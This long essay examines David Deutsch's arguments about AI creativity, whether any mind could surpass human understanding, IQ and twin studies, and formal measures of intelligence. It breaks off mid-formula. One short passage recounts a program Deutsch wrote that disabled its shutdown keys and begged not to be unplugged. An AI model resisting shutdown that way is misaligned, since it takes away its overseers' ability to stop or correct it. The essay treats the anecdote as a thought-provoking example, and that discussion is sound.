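Deutsch would not accept that a Go program has anything like a creative mind. In his 2019 essay, Deutsch uses chess to argue that AI has been developing in nearly the opposite direction. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Any chess position has a finite tree of possible continuations, which is far too big to search completely.
2. Since Alan Turing designed the first chess program in 1948, programmers have improved these programs by confining the search ever more narrowly to the branches most likely to lead to a win.
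3. The goal never changes, and the program judges every branch by it.
4. A creative mind must be able to look for better goals, under constraints that nobody knows in advance, so no idea can be off limits to it.
5. Making a chess program better therefore makes it less like a creative mind.

A person playing chess might enjoy the game, borrow an idea from another interest, or try to win with an amusing arrangement of the pieces. Deutsch says people get better at chess partly by having such thoughts, which the designers of a chess program have ruled out.

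The second step oversimplifies the history, because faster hardware also improved chess programs by letting them examine more positions. A bigger problem is that people narrow their search too. A grandmaster seriously considers only a few moves, and Deutsch's engineer doesn't consider paper wings. If narrowing were the opposite of creativity, experts would be less creative than beginners. AlphaGo's training narrowed its search towards winning, and this led it to moves that human experts had been ignoring.

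The important difference is whether a mind can change what it ignores, and why. A chess program cannot decide that winning is dull. Deutsch's argument therefore works well against chess programs, but it is less clear that it works against AI in general. A language model can switch from discussing chess to discussing tennis, because its designers did not restrict it to one game. To show that a language model cannot be creative either, Deutsch needs more general claims about goals, training and theory.

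### Whether a creative mind must choose its own problems

On *Strange Loop*, a podcast by the company Sana, Deutsch contrasts adding 357 to 753, which he calls mindless because the objective is well defined, with gardening. Gardeners keep guessing what the garden should be as they work on it, rather than starting with a fixed idea. The creativity researcher Mark Runco makes a similar argument. According to Budd and Scarfe, he accepts that AI has produced new and effective things, but calls this "pseudo-creativity", partly because the AI neither found the problems nor had its own motive for solving them. *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (新浪网, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sees AI's next hurdle as starting to ask questions, rather than answering more complicated ones.

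People do revise the tasks they are given. Pope Julius II asked Michelangelo to paint the twelve apostles on the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, and Michelangelo, by his own account, talked him into a more ambitious design.

But people can also be creative without changing the task. In a well-known and probably embellished story, a teacher told a class to add up all the numbers from 1 to 100. The young Carl Friedrich Gauss, later a great mathematician, noticed that 1 + 100, 2 + 99, 3 + 98 and so on all make 101. There are 50 such pairs, so the answer is 50 × 101 = 5,050. The teacher set the problem, and the objective was as well defined as in Deutsch's sum, but Gauss's solution was not mindless. He chose a smaller problem to solve along the way, which was how to pair the numbers. Anyone who solves a hard problem has to find smaller problems like this. A program that does the same has chosen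 some of its problems, even if somebody else chose the main one.

Deutsch also looks for disobedience. He once wrote a program that disabled the keys for switching it off and begged the user not to unplug the computer. He doesn't count this as disobedience, because the program was doing what he had written it to do. He told Naval that he would begin to take a chess program seriously if it said it preferred checkers even though nobody had told it about checkers.

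This test would be difficult to apply to a language model, which has read about checkers, tennis and the refusal of orders, or to people, who also learn from others which games exist. Refusing a task is poor evidence of creativity, because a faulty program can also fail to do what its owner wants. Obedience is equally poor evidence against creativity, because people can use their creativity to conform. In Deutsch's own history of the species, people spent hundreds of thousands of years using it almost entirely to work out what their elders were doing, so that they could copy it.

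Deutsch could reply that these people were still *able* to refuse. This requirement is more plausible, but nobody can test it by waiting for a refusal. Deutsch accepts this, and jokes about a school that gives daily lessons in disobedience and tests pupils on it at the end of term.

### Whether training towards a fixed objective rules it out

Deutsch concludes that creating an artificial person will require giving up the usual method of defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. He argues that objectives are ideas, and that a mind has to be able to criticise and improve them like any others.

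The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley is also suspicious of objectives, for a more practical reason. He argues that the steps towards an ambitious goal often look nothing like the goal, so people who aim straight at the goal will miss those steps. YouTube, for example, started as a video dating site. Budd and Scarfe describe an experiment that grew out of Picbreeder, a website Stanley launched in 2007, where small neural networks drew images. Visitors picked an image, the site generated variations on it, and they chose one to continue from. One series of choices led to a picture of a skull, although the visitors who had chosen its ancestors were not looking for one.

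The network that drew the skull had a very orderly internal structure. Researchers could make the mouth open or the eyes wink by changing different parameters. When Stanley trained the same kind of network directly to copy a Picbreeder image, it produced an almost identical picture, but its internal structure was disordered.

So a program can meet an objective without acquiring the understanding one would expect it to need. But in this case the objective was to copy one finished picture, which the network could do without representing a mouth as something that opens. An objective that covers many different situations might lead a network to form such a representation. AdA, another of Hughes and colleagues' examples, trained on a range of up to 25 billion variations on games in a simulated world. It gradually became able to handle new environments that its designers had kept out of the training,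 although nobody had specified these skills one by one. However, its progress levelled off after about a month, and its designers had built the world it learned in.

Sometimes a search finds an ability that nobody had thought of. Budd and Scarfe mention Boden's example of the "evolved radio", from an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. Their program tested electronic circuits to find an oscillator, which generates a regular signal of its own. One circuit it found was instead a radio receiver, which produced its signal by picking up waves from nearby computers.

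Human beings are the most important counterexample. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and it produced creatures that take vows of celibacy and prove theorems. Deutsch himself thinks that creativity evolved because it helped people to acquire their culture, and that they only later used it for science. If he is right, a process that favoured an ability for one use produced an ability with no fixed use. Natural selection does differ from an examiner with a list of correct answers, and Deutsch could insist on that difference. But his main objection to evolving an artificial person in a virtual world is that it would be immoral, because it would probably cause suffering. That is a good reason not to try it, but it doesn't show that the attempt would fail.

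A more general reply to Deutsch is that all creation is a kind of search. A comment in *Creative blocks*, an online discussion of one of his essays, argues that creativity must be a search and that the "no free lunch" theorem leaves no shortcut. Under this theorem, no search method beats any other on average over all possible problems. But there can still be shortcuts for the problems people actually have, which are far from random. Deutsch denies that thinking has a fixed objective, but he doesn't deny that it is a search.

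However, Deutsch also accepts that an artificial person could be a completely deterministic program, whose fixed rules would produce all its changes of mind, including its changes of goal. So running on fixed rules does not show that a system is unable to invent goals. Deutsch adds that nobody could prove in advance, without running such a program, what it will never think. This does little to distinguish it from other programs, since Turing proved that no general method can tell even whether a given program will ever stop. Many programs that have nothing to do with thinking are unpredictable in the same way.

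### Whether the theory has to come first

Deutsch expects the breakthrough to come from philosophy. In his 2012 *Aeon* essay, he argues that without Popper's theory of knowledge, nobody can begin to guess what an artificial person's program would have to do. On *Strange Loop*, he says the first sign of success would be a book or paper, rather than anything in the machine, that explained what general intelligence is and why a program with a certain property would have it.

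Deutsch told Naval that nobody is going to program a functionality they cannot specify. But evolution produced creativity without a theory of it, and bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. Developers training a neural network have to specify only what they will reward, and they often discover afterwards what the network can do. Deutsch also points out that humans have creativity and apes do not, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He takes this as a sign that a single idea might be enough. It also implies that blind variation and selection found the necessary change within several million years.

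A theory could still settle arguments about which systems are creative. Like Turing, Deutsch expects that people will know an artificial person when they see one, but he doubts that this ability will help anyone build one. His doubt is reasonable if creativity is all or nothing, because trial and error works by keeping small improvements, and there would be none to keep until a program was fully creative. If creativity comes in degrees, developers could approach it gradually, without a theory.

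### The cat and the door

Patel raised this question with Deutsch using the example of a cat that wants to get through a closed door. The cat climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the door handle, though it has never seen a cat or a person open a door that way. Patel saw this as a conjecture that weight on the handle would open the door, followed by an experiment. He suggested that the cat has a limited form of creativity.

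Deutsch replied that animals constantly cope with situations they have never met. A wolf that chases a rabbit through a forest has never seen that exact pattern of trees, but its genes contain a sophisticated program for steering round them. A cat's program for jumping onto branches might work just as well on door handles. He compared this with a dog caught in a bush, which can only shake itself because it doesn't know that it might get out by doing something that briefly makes matters worse.

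Deutsch argues that a wolf's behaviour cannot be creative because the same program would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. But this would also be true of a deterministic artificial person, whom Deutsch would call creative. Whether a cat that opens a door is being creative depends on whether it has any idea of why the door opens.

To test whether a cat understands how a door handle works, we could change the handle so that it opens the door only when pushed up. A cat that has merely learned that jumping works will go on jumping, while one that understands that moving the handle releases the door might try pushing from below. In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or pressing a lever. Their escape times fell gradually over many trials, and he concluded that they were learning by trial and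 error. This supports Deutsch's view that cats do not explain things, but not his view that the solution was already in their genes. A cat that discovers a way out has done something valuable and, for that cat, new, as the standard definition of creativity requires.

Deutsch thinks explanatory creativity is all or nothing. He told Naval that once a program can do the basic thing, it can do everything. Computational universality is a precedent for such a jump, but a pocket calculator can still calculate without it. Similarly, minds above some threshold might be able to create any explanation, while animals or programs below it might create a few. Deutsch's claim about the threshold and Patel's claim about the cat would then both be correct.

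How much a mind creates is different from whether it has the capacity to create. Deutsch believes that prehistoric people had the full capacity but hardly ever used it to innovate. If he is right, a mind can go a long time without creating anything new and still have that capacity. A few successes also wouldn't show that a mind has the full capacity.

### A proof made to order

AI systems can now take a mathematical statement and return a correct proof that nobody has seen before. Such a proof is creative by the standard definition because it is new and valuable. Runco would call it pseudo-creative because the program did not find the problem. Budd and Scarfe disagree, noting that nobody calls what a jet does pseudo-flying, though it flies by a very different process from an albatross. Similarly, they argue, it may not matter whether a program cares about the theorem. But they do require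 the idea to *originate* in the program. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* by chance would not be its author, because the same process would almost certainly never produce anything like it again.

Deutsch told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as any other knowledge, so by his own standards a proof can contain a new explanation, though not every proof does. One program could establish that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time, and another could find Gauss's method of grouping them into 50 pairs that each add up to 101. A proof checker would accept both, but only the pairing shows why the total is 5,050. It also has reach, because the same idea gives n(n + 1)/2 for the sum of the numbers from 1 to any n. To find out whether a program has been creative in Deutsch's sense, one would have to read the proof and see whether it contains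 an idea like this that the program did not get from its input.

Another question is who should get the credit for what a program produces. When Patel asked about an AI that taught itself to make a fortune on the stock market, Deutsch replied that the valuable thing would be the owner's idea of how to search for profitable trades. Ada Lovelace made a similar point in the nineteenth century about the Analytical Engine, an early design for a computer. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

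This argument is convincing when a person has worked out the trick and the machine only repeats it. It also applies when a person does the selecting. Budd and Scarfe argue that if someone must read a thousand computer-written poems to find one good one, the value comes from the reader. But a proof checker can reject bad proofs without any human taste. And if one general program proves theorems in many fields by methods its makers did not know, the makers ordered it to look for proofs without knowing how to order it to find these particular ones. The person who gave it the problem contributed something, but no more than the teacher who told Gauss's class to add up the numbers.

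## Whether any mind could think what humans cannot

If a program can create explanations, some of them might be beyond any human, just as the cause of an eclipse is beyond a dog. Deutsch thinks this is impossible. He gives his reasons briefly in Deutsch's 2019 essay and at more length in his interview with Patel. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. All thinking is a form of computation.
2. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
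3. The human brain is a universal computer.
4. So a human brain can think anything an AGI can, unless it runs out of time or memory.
5. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as any AGI has.
6. So no mind can be qualitatively superior to a person.

Physics gives the argument some support. If Deutsch is right that a universal computer could emulate any physical object, then no alien brain or future chip could compute something that an ordinary computer with enough time and storage could not. Most critics accept this, but they have more doubts about the brain and about whether being able to run a thought is the same as being able to understand it.

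### Whether thinking is only computation

In Walker's podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that a computer could simulate a brain, but he thinks the simulation might run without being conscious, with "no one home". Deutsch replies that if someone replaced your neurons one at a time with silicon chips, you wouldn't notice. Pinker answers that an outside observer wouldn't notice, but for you it might be like falling asleep. Deutsch calls this dualism, the belief that a mind is something in addition to the physical processes in the brain. Pinker disagrees, saying that feelings might depend on the material brains are made of.

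Whether machines have experiences matters a great deal for how people should treat them, but less for what they could explain. A physicist with a silicon brain who felt nothing could still write the same papers. If Pinker's doubt is justified, machines might lack experiences that humans have. They might also have experiences that humans lack, but a simulation without those experiences could solve the same problems.

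### A finite brain that nobody can reprogram

Strictly speaking, a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. Deutsch points out that no laptop has it either. A laptop still behaves exactly like a universal machine as long as the task fits in its memory. An AGI's memory would be finite too, so the brain's finite memory does not show that an AGI could think in ways that humans cannot.

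A more serious difference is that nobody can wipe a brain and load another mind into it, the way they can load a new program onto a laptop. People have to learn new ideas, and what they can learn depends on what is already in their heads. Some of that may be impossible to change. A brain could then be limited in the same way as a games console that contains a universal chip but accepts only the manufacturer's games.

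Deutsch's comments about apes make this problem worse. He told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to the ape's neurons to transfer the program from a human mind. He thinks the ape's smaller memory might not matter much, because people use only a little of what they know at any one time. He also thinks doing this would be highly immoral, because it would put a person into deficient hardware.

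If Deutsch is right, apes mainly lack the program. But then the universality of our brains alone can't make us the equals of every possible mind, since it would make apes our equals too. Someone who expects AGIs to stand above humans as humans stand above apes can accept everything Deutsch says about hardware and still argue that an AGI might have a better program, which humans could acquire only if someone rewrote their neurons.

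Deutsch therefore also needs the premise that the program humans already run makes them universal explainers. This is a claim about software, and computational universality doesn't prove it.

In his conversation with Pinker, Deutsch argues that any mind that is incapable of thinking about some subject must eventually run into a dead end. He gives the example of uranium. Nobody in 1900 would have listed the properties of the uranium atom among the knowledge needed to produce plenty of electricity by 2000, but a machine that couldn't think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Humans have made rapid progress for several centuries without reaching a dead end, which is some evidence that they have no such restriction. But we would also expect this if the dead end is still ahead of us.

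### Following the steps without understanding them

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he answers them by following a rule book that tells him which symbols to write. His answers are so good that the people outside think he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rule book and his notes, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese.

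Suppose the rule book in Searle's Chinese room contains the program of an AGI that has discovered a new theory of physics. With enough paper and time, the man in the room could work through the program and write out the theory. Searle would say that nobody in the room has understood it, while his critics would say that the whole system has but the man still hasn't. On either view, a person can carry out all the steps of a thought without being able to think it.

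In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." Unlike the man in the room, Einstein decided what to write down and why, and could use the results in his next thought. A six-year-old might learn to copy out a proof in advanced algebra by following rules about symbols, but could not work out what was on the last page if it went missing.

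Deutsch's better answer is to add the extra memory to the brain itself. If it worked closely enough with the rest of the brain, a person could think with it instead of just following its instructions, and might then understand the new theory. But this shows what people could understand after an upgrade, while the original question was whether an AGI could think things that people as they are never could. Perhaps the upgraded person still counts as the same person, as adults do when they understand things they couldn't grasp at six. Even so, that would not help anyone who had to deal with an AGI before getting the upgrade.

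The difference between computing and understanding also helps Deutsch in one way. He told Patel that if the laws of physics included a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it as f(x) and study its properties. They couldn't make some predictions, but they could still understand the law. Similarly, you can understand how a lottery machine works without being able to predict the numbers. So even if a calculation is too big for a human brain, humans may still be able to understand what it is about.

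### Limits set by time and memory

Universality says nothing about how long a computation takes. Computer scientists usually describe a method by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Suppose that one method for solving a problem takes n<sup>3</sup> steps and another takes 2<sup>n</sup>. On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, they would take roughly this long:

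| Size of problem (n) | n<sup>3</sup> steps | 2<sup>n</sup> steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.008 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 40 | 0.06 milliseconds | 18 minutes |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 36 years |
| 80 | 0.5 milliseconds | 38 million years |

Better hardware makes little difference to the slow method. A computer a thousand times faster would solve the problem of size 60 in about 13 days, but a problem of size 70 would again take about 37 years. Someone who discovered the n<sup>3</sup> method could easily beat that faster computer using an old machine.

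This partly supports Deutsch, because methods are knowledge, and people can learn methods that someone else discovered. A mind that found better methods would keep its lead only if it hid them or found new ones faster than others could learn them. But this also shows how two universal minds could differ enormously in what they get done. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025), a short online critique of Deutsch, compares his position to the claim that all universal computers are equally capable, even though some are much faster or have much more memory.

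Deutsch grants both of these limits but would not accept this comparison. He told Patel that one can understand universality only by distinguishing these limits from limits on the kinds of computation a mind can perform.

The slow method's long running times matter only when someone wants an exact solution and has to use that method to get it. A delivery company, for example, can accept a route a few per cent longer than the shortest one. If a problem has no fast method for finding an exact solution, an AGI will face the same limit as humans.

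Some delays have nothing to do with thinking. Pinker gives the example of clinical trials, which take time however clever the researchers are. Deutsch agrees that an AGI would have to do experiments to improve its own hardware, which would take time.

Limits on memory are harder to overcome than limits on time when an explanation has many parts that a person must consider together. People usually group the parts, as when an engineer thinks of "the engine" and ignores the pistons. This works if the parts fall into groups that don't affect each other much. Some true explanations may not have that structure, and a mind that could hold a million parts at once would not need it.

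### Truths that might be closed to human minds

Some thinkers believe that humans could not understand everything even with more time and memory. Rees's suggestion about extraterrestrials is one version of this view. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which humans may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. His example is a rat that can learn to run many mazes, but not one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, because it cannot form the idea of a prime number. Humans are animals too, so Chomsky expects that there are truths they similarly cannot grasp.

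The philosopher Colin McGinn gave a more detailed argument in 1989. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to something if the mind's ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. He thought humans were closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We know about our own consciousness through introspection, which never shows us the brain, and about brains through our senses, which never show us consciousness. McGinn argued that neither source, nor any theory built from them, would give us the concept that connects brains to consciousness.

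In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replies to Rees that if the brain's "capacity" means speed and memory, computers can make up for what the brain lacks. If capacity means something no machine could add, he regards Rees's claim as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than the story of Persephone.

The second part of Deutsch's argument is unconvincing because he treats "humans can't explain this" as if it meant "nobody can explain this." Prime numbers are not supernatural, even though no rat will ever understand them. McGinn also insisted that the connection between brains and consciousness is natural, and that a different kind of mind might understand it.

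He has a better reply to the idea that aliens might have special brain parts for concepts that we lack. He told Patel that any such part must communicate with the rest of the brain through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals and chemicals could do the same job. If someone was born without the part of the brain needed for love, such a device would let them feel love. The same would apply to a human who lacked an alien's special part for physics.

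This reply may well be correct, but it concedes that the person couldn't have had the thought without the new part. It also assumes that the rest of the brain could use the new part's signals. A camera, for example, does not help someone whose brain has never learned to interpret images, at least not straight away.

Deutsch also asks people who believe in such limits to explain them. He admits to Patel that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. But he thinks every argument that a particular problem is insoluble is a bad explanation, because people could make the same argument about anything. He compares such arguments to the theory that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago. Mathematicians, by contrast, can prove that certain questions are undecidable, and the proof shows why.

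This is a reasonable demand, and Rees's speculation doesn't meet it. McGinn at least tries to, by specifying which ways of forming concepts we have and why they fall short. Deutsch could answer that people guess concepts rather than derive them from what they observe. Nobody had seen curved spacetime when Einstein used it to explain gravity. McGinn could reply that people had seen curved surfaces and extended the idea, and that nothing we have seen offers a similar starting point for explaining consciousness.

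Deutsch's own claim also needs an explanation. We can't list the thoughts that humans are unable to have, so our failure to find any is weak evidence that there are none. Humans do differ from the rat in Chomsky's maze, though, because the rat doesn't know it has missed a rule, while humans can at least ask how brains produce consciousness. Someone who can state a problem can make guesses about it and criticise them, which a rat can't do.

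### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a similar argument in public in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence was "complete BS" and that human intelligence only seems general to us. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun had called human intelligence "quite specialized" in an earlier talk in Paris, which is transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

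Hassabis said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problems it learns from. By "general" he means that a system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and today's large AI models come close to this.

LeCun's main example was chess, which he said humans "suck" at because they don't have enough memory to explore many lines of play. Hassabis replied that it was amazing that humans, whose brains had evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

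Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player ever, is good at chess only compared with other humans, and that it's no longer difficult to write a program that plays much better. They doubt that brains are even approximately universal computers, but say the question hardly matters because, with limited time, memory and attention, we can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

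A panel with ten switches and a lamp has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible switch settings. If a rule specifies whether the lamp is on for each setting, there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> possible rules, a number with 309 digits. No brain could learn more than a negligible fraction of them.

But no data centre could either. Nearly all of these rules are lists of 1,024 answers with no pattern, so there is nothing in them to understand. This argument shows that every finite mind is specialised, including every AI, but not that an AI could understand important explanations that humans could not.

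Chess is a better example because machines do something there that people find interesting and can't match. But LeCun himself attributes our weakness at chess to limits on speed and memory, which Deutsch already accepts. Goldfeder and colleagues say that we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. But we noticed our blind spot in chess and built machines that don't have it.

Deutsch and Pinker disagreed in much the same way about washing machines. Deutsch pointed out that his washing machine contains a universal computer, because programming a general-purpose chip became cheaper than designing a special circuit. Pinker replied that nobody should try to play video games on it. Both are right about the chip. Hassabis uses "general" to describe what a system could learn in theory, while LeCun wants to know what it can learn in practice.

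### What differences between people show

If all people are universal explainers, it may seem odd that some learn so much more easily than others. In his essay *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022), Patel rejects Deutsch's theory because it can't explain "why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". He proposes a "Hardware+Scaling hypothesis", though he admits that it has problems too, according to *Episode 54*, a podcast about the essay. *Episode 53* of the same podcast reports that Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's ideas, argues instead that everyone has an equal capacity to learn.

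In the interview, Patel cited a survey in which 21–24% of American adults scored at the lowest of five levels of literacy. He said these people couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could really have created the theory of quantum computing.

The survey shows less than Patel claimed. The National Center for Education Statistics' *Adult Literacy in America* (1993) gives the first results, from about 26,000 adults. According to a summary by OLRC, an adult-literacy centre in Ohio, people at the lowest level can do a single sum if the form gives them the numbers and makes clear what to do. The summary's example is adding two numbers on a bank deposit slip, which is almost exactly what Patel said they couldn't do.

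The survey also tested literacy in English, so a physicist who had just arrived from Peru and read only Spanish could have scored at the lowest level. According to the 1993 report's preface, some 32 million people in the United States spoke a language other than English. A low score may be due to language, schooling or poor eyesight as well as slow thinking.

Deutsch accepts that severe brain damage can stop someone from learning to read a driving licence, but he told Patel that if the problem affects 24% of the population, it is "definitely not hardware". He attributes the other cases to knowledge, interests and culture. Hall would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to a foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Deutsch says that someone who grew up thinking in terms of pride and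 fear rather than logic would have to learn much more than English to understand quantum computers.

These examples show that people can fail to learn something they are able to learn. But a common difficulty can still be a matter of hardware. Short-sightedness, for example, is at least as common, and it is caused by the shape of the eye. Patel also asked why people who do badly on these tests so often end up in jobs that seem to require less thought. Deutsch replied that a society builds its jobs around the skills of its educated members, just as a company labels all its doors in one language. This would explain why people without those skills do badly at work, but not why they found the skills hard to acquire.

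### Identical twins who grew up apart

Patel also cited identical twins adopted by different families, whose IQ scores he said have a correlation of 0.8, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Horvath and Fabricant (2025), in *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart*, report that earlier studies found a similar correlation of about 0.75 and an average difference of about 8 points. Beautiful Minds' *Schooling impacts IQ* gives average differences of 6 points for identical twins who grew up together, 12 for other siblings and 16.9 for strangers.

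Separated identical twins are more alike than ordinary siblings who shared a home, and many psychologists see this as strong evidence that genes affect IQ. But Joseph (2022) argues in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart* that the best-known study of separated twins failed to show any genetic influence. One of his objections concerns cohort effects, the similarities between people who grew up at the same time. Twins are always the same age, and most separated pairs grew up in the same country, so they would have had some things in common even if their genes had been different.

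Horvath and Fabricant looked at how the twins' schooling affected the results. They divided 87 pairs into three groups:

| Twins' schooling | Average IQ difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 5.8 points | 0.87 |
| Somewhat different | 12.1 points | 0.80 |
| Very different | 15.1 points | 0.56 |

Identical twins with very different schooling differed in IQ almost as much as strangers do, though there were only 10 such pairs, according to ScienceAlert's *Identical twins can have significant IQ differences, shock study reveals*. Some twins may also have got more schooling because they were already doing better. Either way, identical twins have almost exactly the same genes, so something else must have caused most of the difference between them.

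The correlations and the point differences don't fit together very well. If IQ scores in the middle group had been as spread out as in the general population, a correlation of 0.80 would imply an average difference of about 7.6 points, rather than 12.1. The scores in this group were probably more spread out, which makes a correlation look higher. Twins' scores can therefore correlate highly even when the differences within pairs are large.

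Other studies of separated twins have had mixed results. *Psychologists found a "striking" difference in intelligence after examining twins raised apart* (Dolan, 2022) describes only one pair, who grew up in South Korea and the United States. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time* covers a study that followed young separated twins and found that their IQs became more alike as they got older.

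Pinker offers a possible explanation for this. Small children live in the environment their parents choose, but older ones can choose more for themselves. A child whose genes make learning easy may spend more time in libraries, which will raise the child's IQ further. The environment then does affect IQ, but genes influence which environment the child gets.

Deutsch suggests less direct routes from genes to IQ. People might treat good-looking children differently, for example, and identical twins look alike wherever they grow up. He told Patel that the cause could even be how well adults treat a child between three and a half and four and a half years old, in some way that nobody has identified. Patel objected that different sets of parents would all have to respond to the same trait, a trait that researchers had never noticed. Deutsch answered that parents know a huge amount about their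 children without being aware of most of it.

This is possible, but it's a poor explanation by Deutsch's own standard because it's very easy to vary. The trait and the kind of treatment it leads to are both unknown, and almost any would do. Deutsch says in his defence that "it might be hardware" doesn't explain much either. Patel did mention one physical difference, skull size, which has a correlation of about 0.3 with IQ. That would account for only 0.3<sup>2</sup> = 9% of the variation in IQ, and it doesn't show how a bigger skull would help.

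Deutsch mainly objects that the debate about genes and environment leaves out creativity. He gives the example of Michael Chang, who was short for a tennis player and may have become so good because he put more thought into making up for it. Pinker points out that even identical twins who grow up together often have quite different personalities, and he suspects that chance events in brain development are part of the reason. Deutsch would rather say that only one twin decided that independence mattered more than praise.

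A large genetic effect on IQ would not refute the claim that people are universal explainers. As Pinker explains, heritability measures how much of the difference between people in a particular group is due to their genes. It doesn't measure what any one of them could learn. Height is highly heritable, but the average height in many countries rose during the twentieth century because children were eating better.

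To test Deutsch's claim directly, researchers would have to give people with low IQ scores a good reason to learn quantum computing, excellent teachers and as many decades as they needed. Twin studies can't show how that would turn out, but they do count against Hall's view that everyone has an equal capacity to learn, if that includes learning equally fast. Speed matters because someone who needs eighty years to master a subject that others learn in four will probably never contribute anything to it, even if they could eventually understand all of it.

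## Ways of defining and measuring intelligence by results

IQ scores let psychologists compare one person with another, but they were never meant for comparing a person with a machine. That comparison would need a definition of intelligence that applies to any kind of mind. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) found no standard definition among those they gathered, though many involved an agent that succeeds at some goal by adapting to its surroundings. Yudkowsky reviewed the same list in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* and complained that the definitions from dictionaries and psychologists were "mere black boxes containing human parts". Words such as "reasoning" and "understanding" help only a reader who already knows what people are like.

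Several researchers have proposed formulas instead, and these can disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent. Suppose agents A and B each play a coin-guessing game, run a maze and trade in a market, with these results:

| Environment | Shortest program that simulates it (K) | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 2 bits | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Maze | 3 bits | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Market | 5 bits | 0.9 | 0 |

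The highest possible score is 1. In each environment, A uses 10 units of computation and B uses 1,000. Real programs would be far longer than 5 bits, but short ones keep the arithmetic simple. A has the higher unweighted average score, 0.63 to B's 0.43.

### Success across all environments

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter turned their definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. The agent and the environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The intelligence of an agent π is then

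Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a program could simulate. V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is never more than 1. K is the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment, so an environment's weight halves with every extra bit, as in Solomonoff's method. With only three environments, the two agents get:

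- A: 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.216
- B: 0.9/4 + 0.4/8 + 0/32 = 0.275

B wins, although it did worse in two of the three environments, because the coin game has eight times the weight of the market.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favour simple ones because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations. In an intelligence test, for example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. But the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. Someone who answered 58 would be marked wrong, even though that answer follows a real pattern.

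The weights matter because for every maze that rewards turning left after a red light, another rewards turning right. If the two always counted equally, the "no free lunch" theorem would apply and learning from experience would not help on average, as Hibbard (2008) proved for a finite version of the measure.

The formula gives sensible rankings in simple cases. An agent that acts at random gets a low score. An agent scores higher if it records what happened after each action, usually repeats the action that has earned the most reward, and tries something random one time in ten. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complicated environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score.

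Legg and Hutter also had to decide how much an agent's early rewards should count. Suppose one agent always guesses at random, while another gets its first 100 guesses wrong and the next 4,900 right. The random guesser is ahead at first but later falls behind, so which agent is better depends on how long we are willing to wait. Legg and Hutter make the weighting of early and late rewards part of the environment, which can give its limited total reward early or late.

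They admit that the choice of programming language can affect the ranking. In a language that described the market in 3 bits instead of 5, A would score 0.300 and overtake B, though neither agent had changed. They expect the choice to matter little for very capable agents, but it could matter a lot for simple ones. Because no general procedure can calculate K, they also suggest replacing it with a measure that counts how long the environment's program takes to run as well. That would help with the calculation, but it still wouldn't lower B's score for using a hundred times as much computation as A.

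### Dividing by computation

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, makes two changes to the formula. He lets whoever uses it choose how much each environment counts, and how much each goal counts within an environment. He also measures success over a period that suits the goal, since it makes no sense to judge a farmer after a week. He calls the result *pragmatic general intelligence*:

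Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × V(π, μ, g, T)

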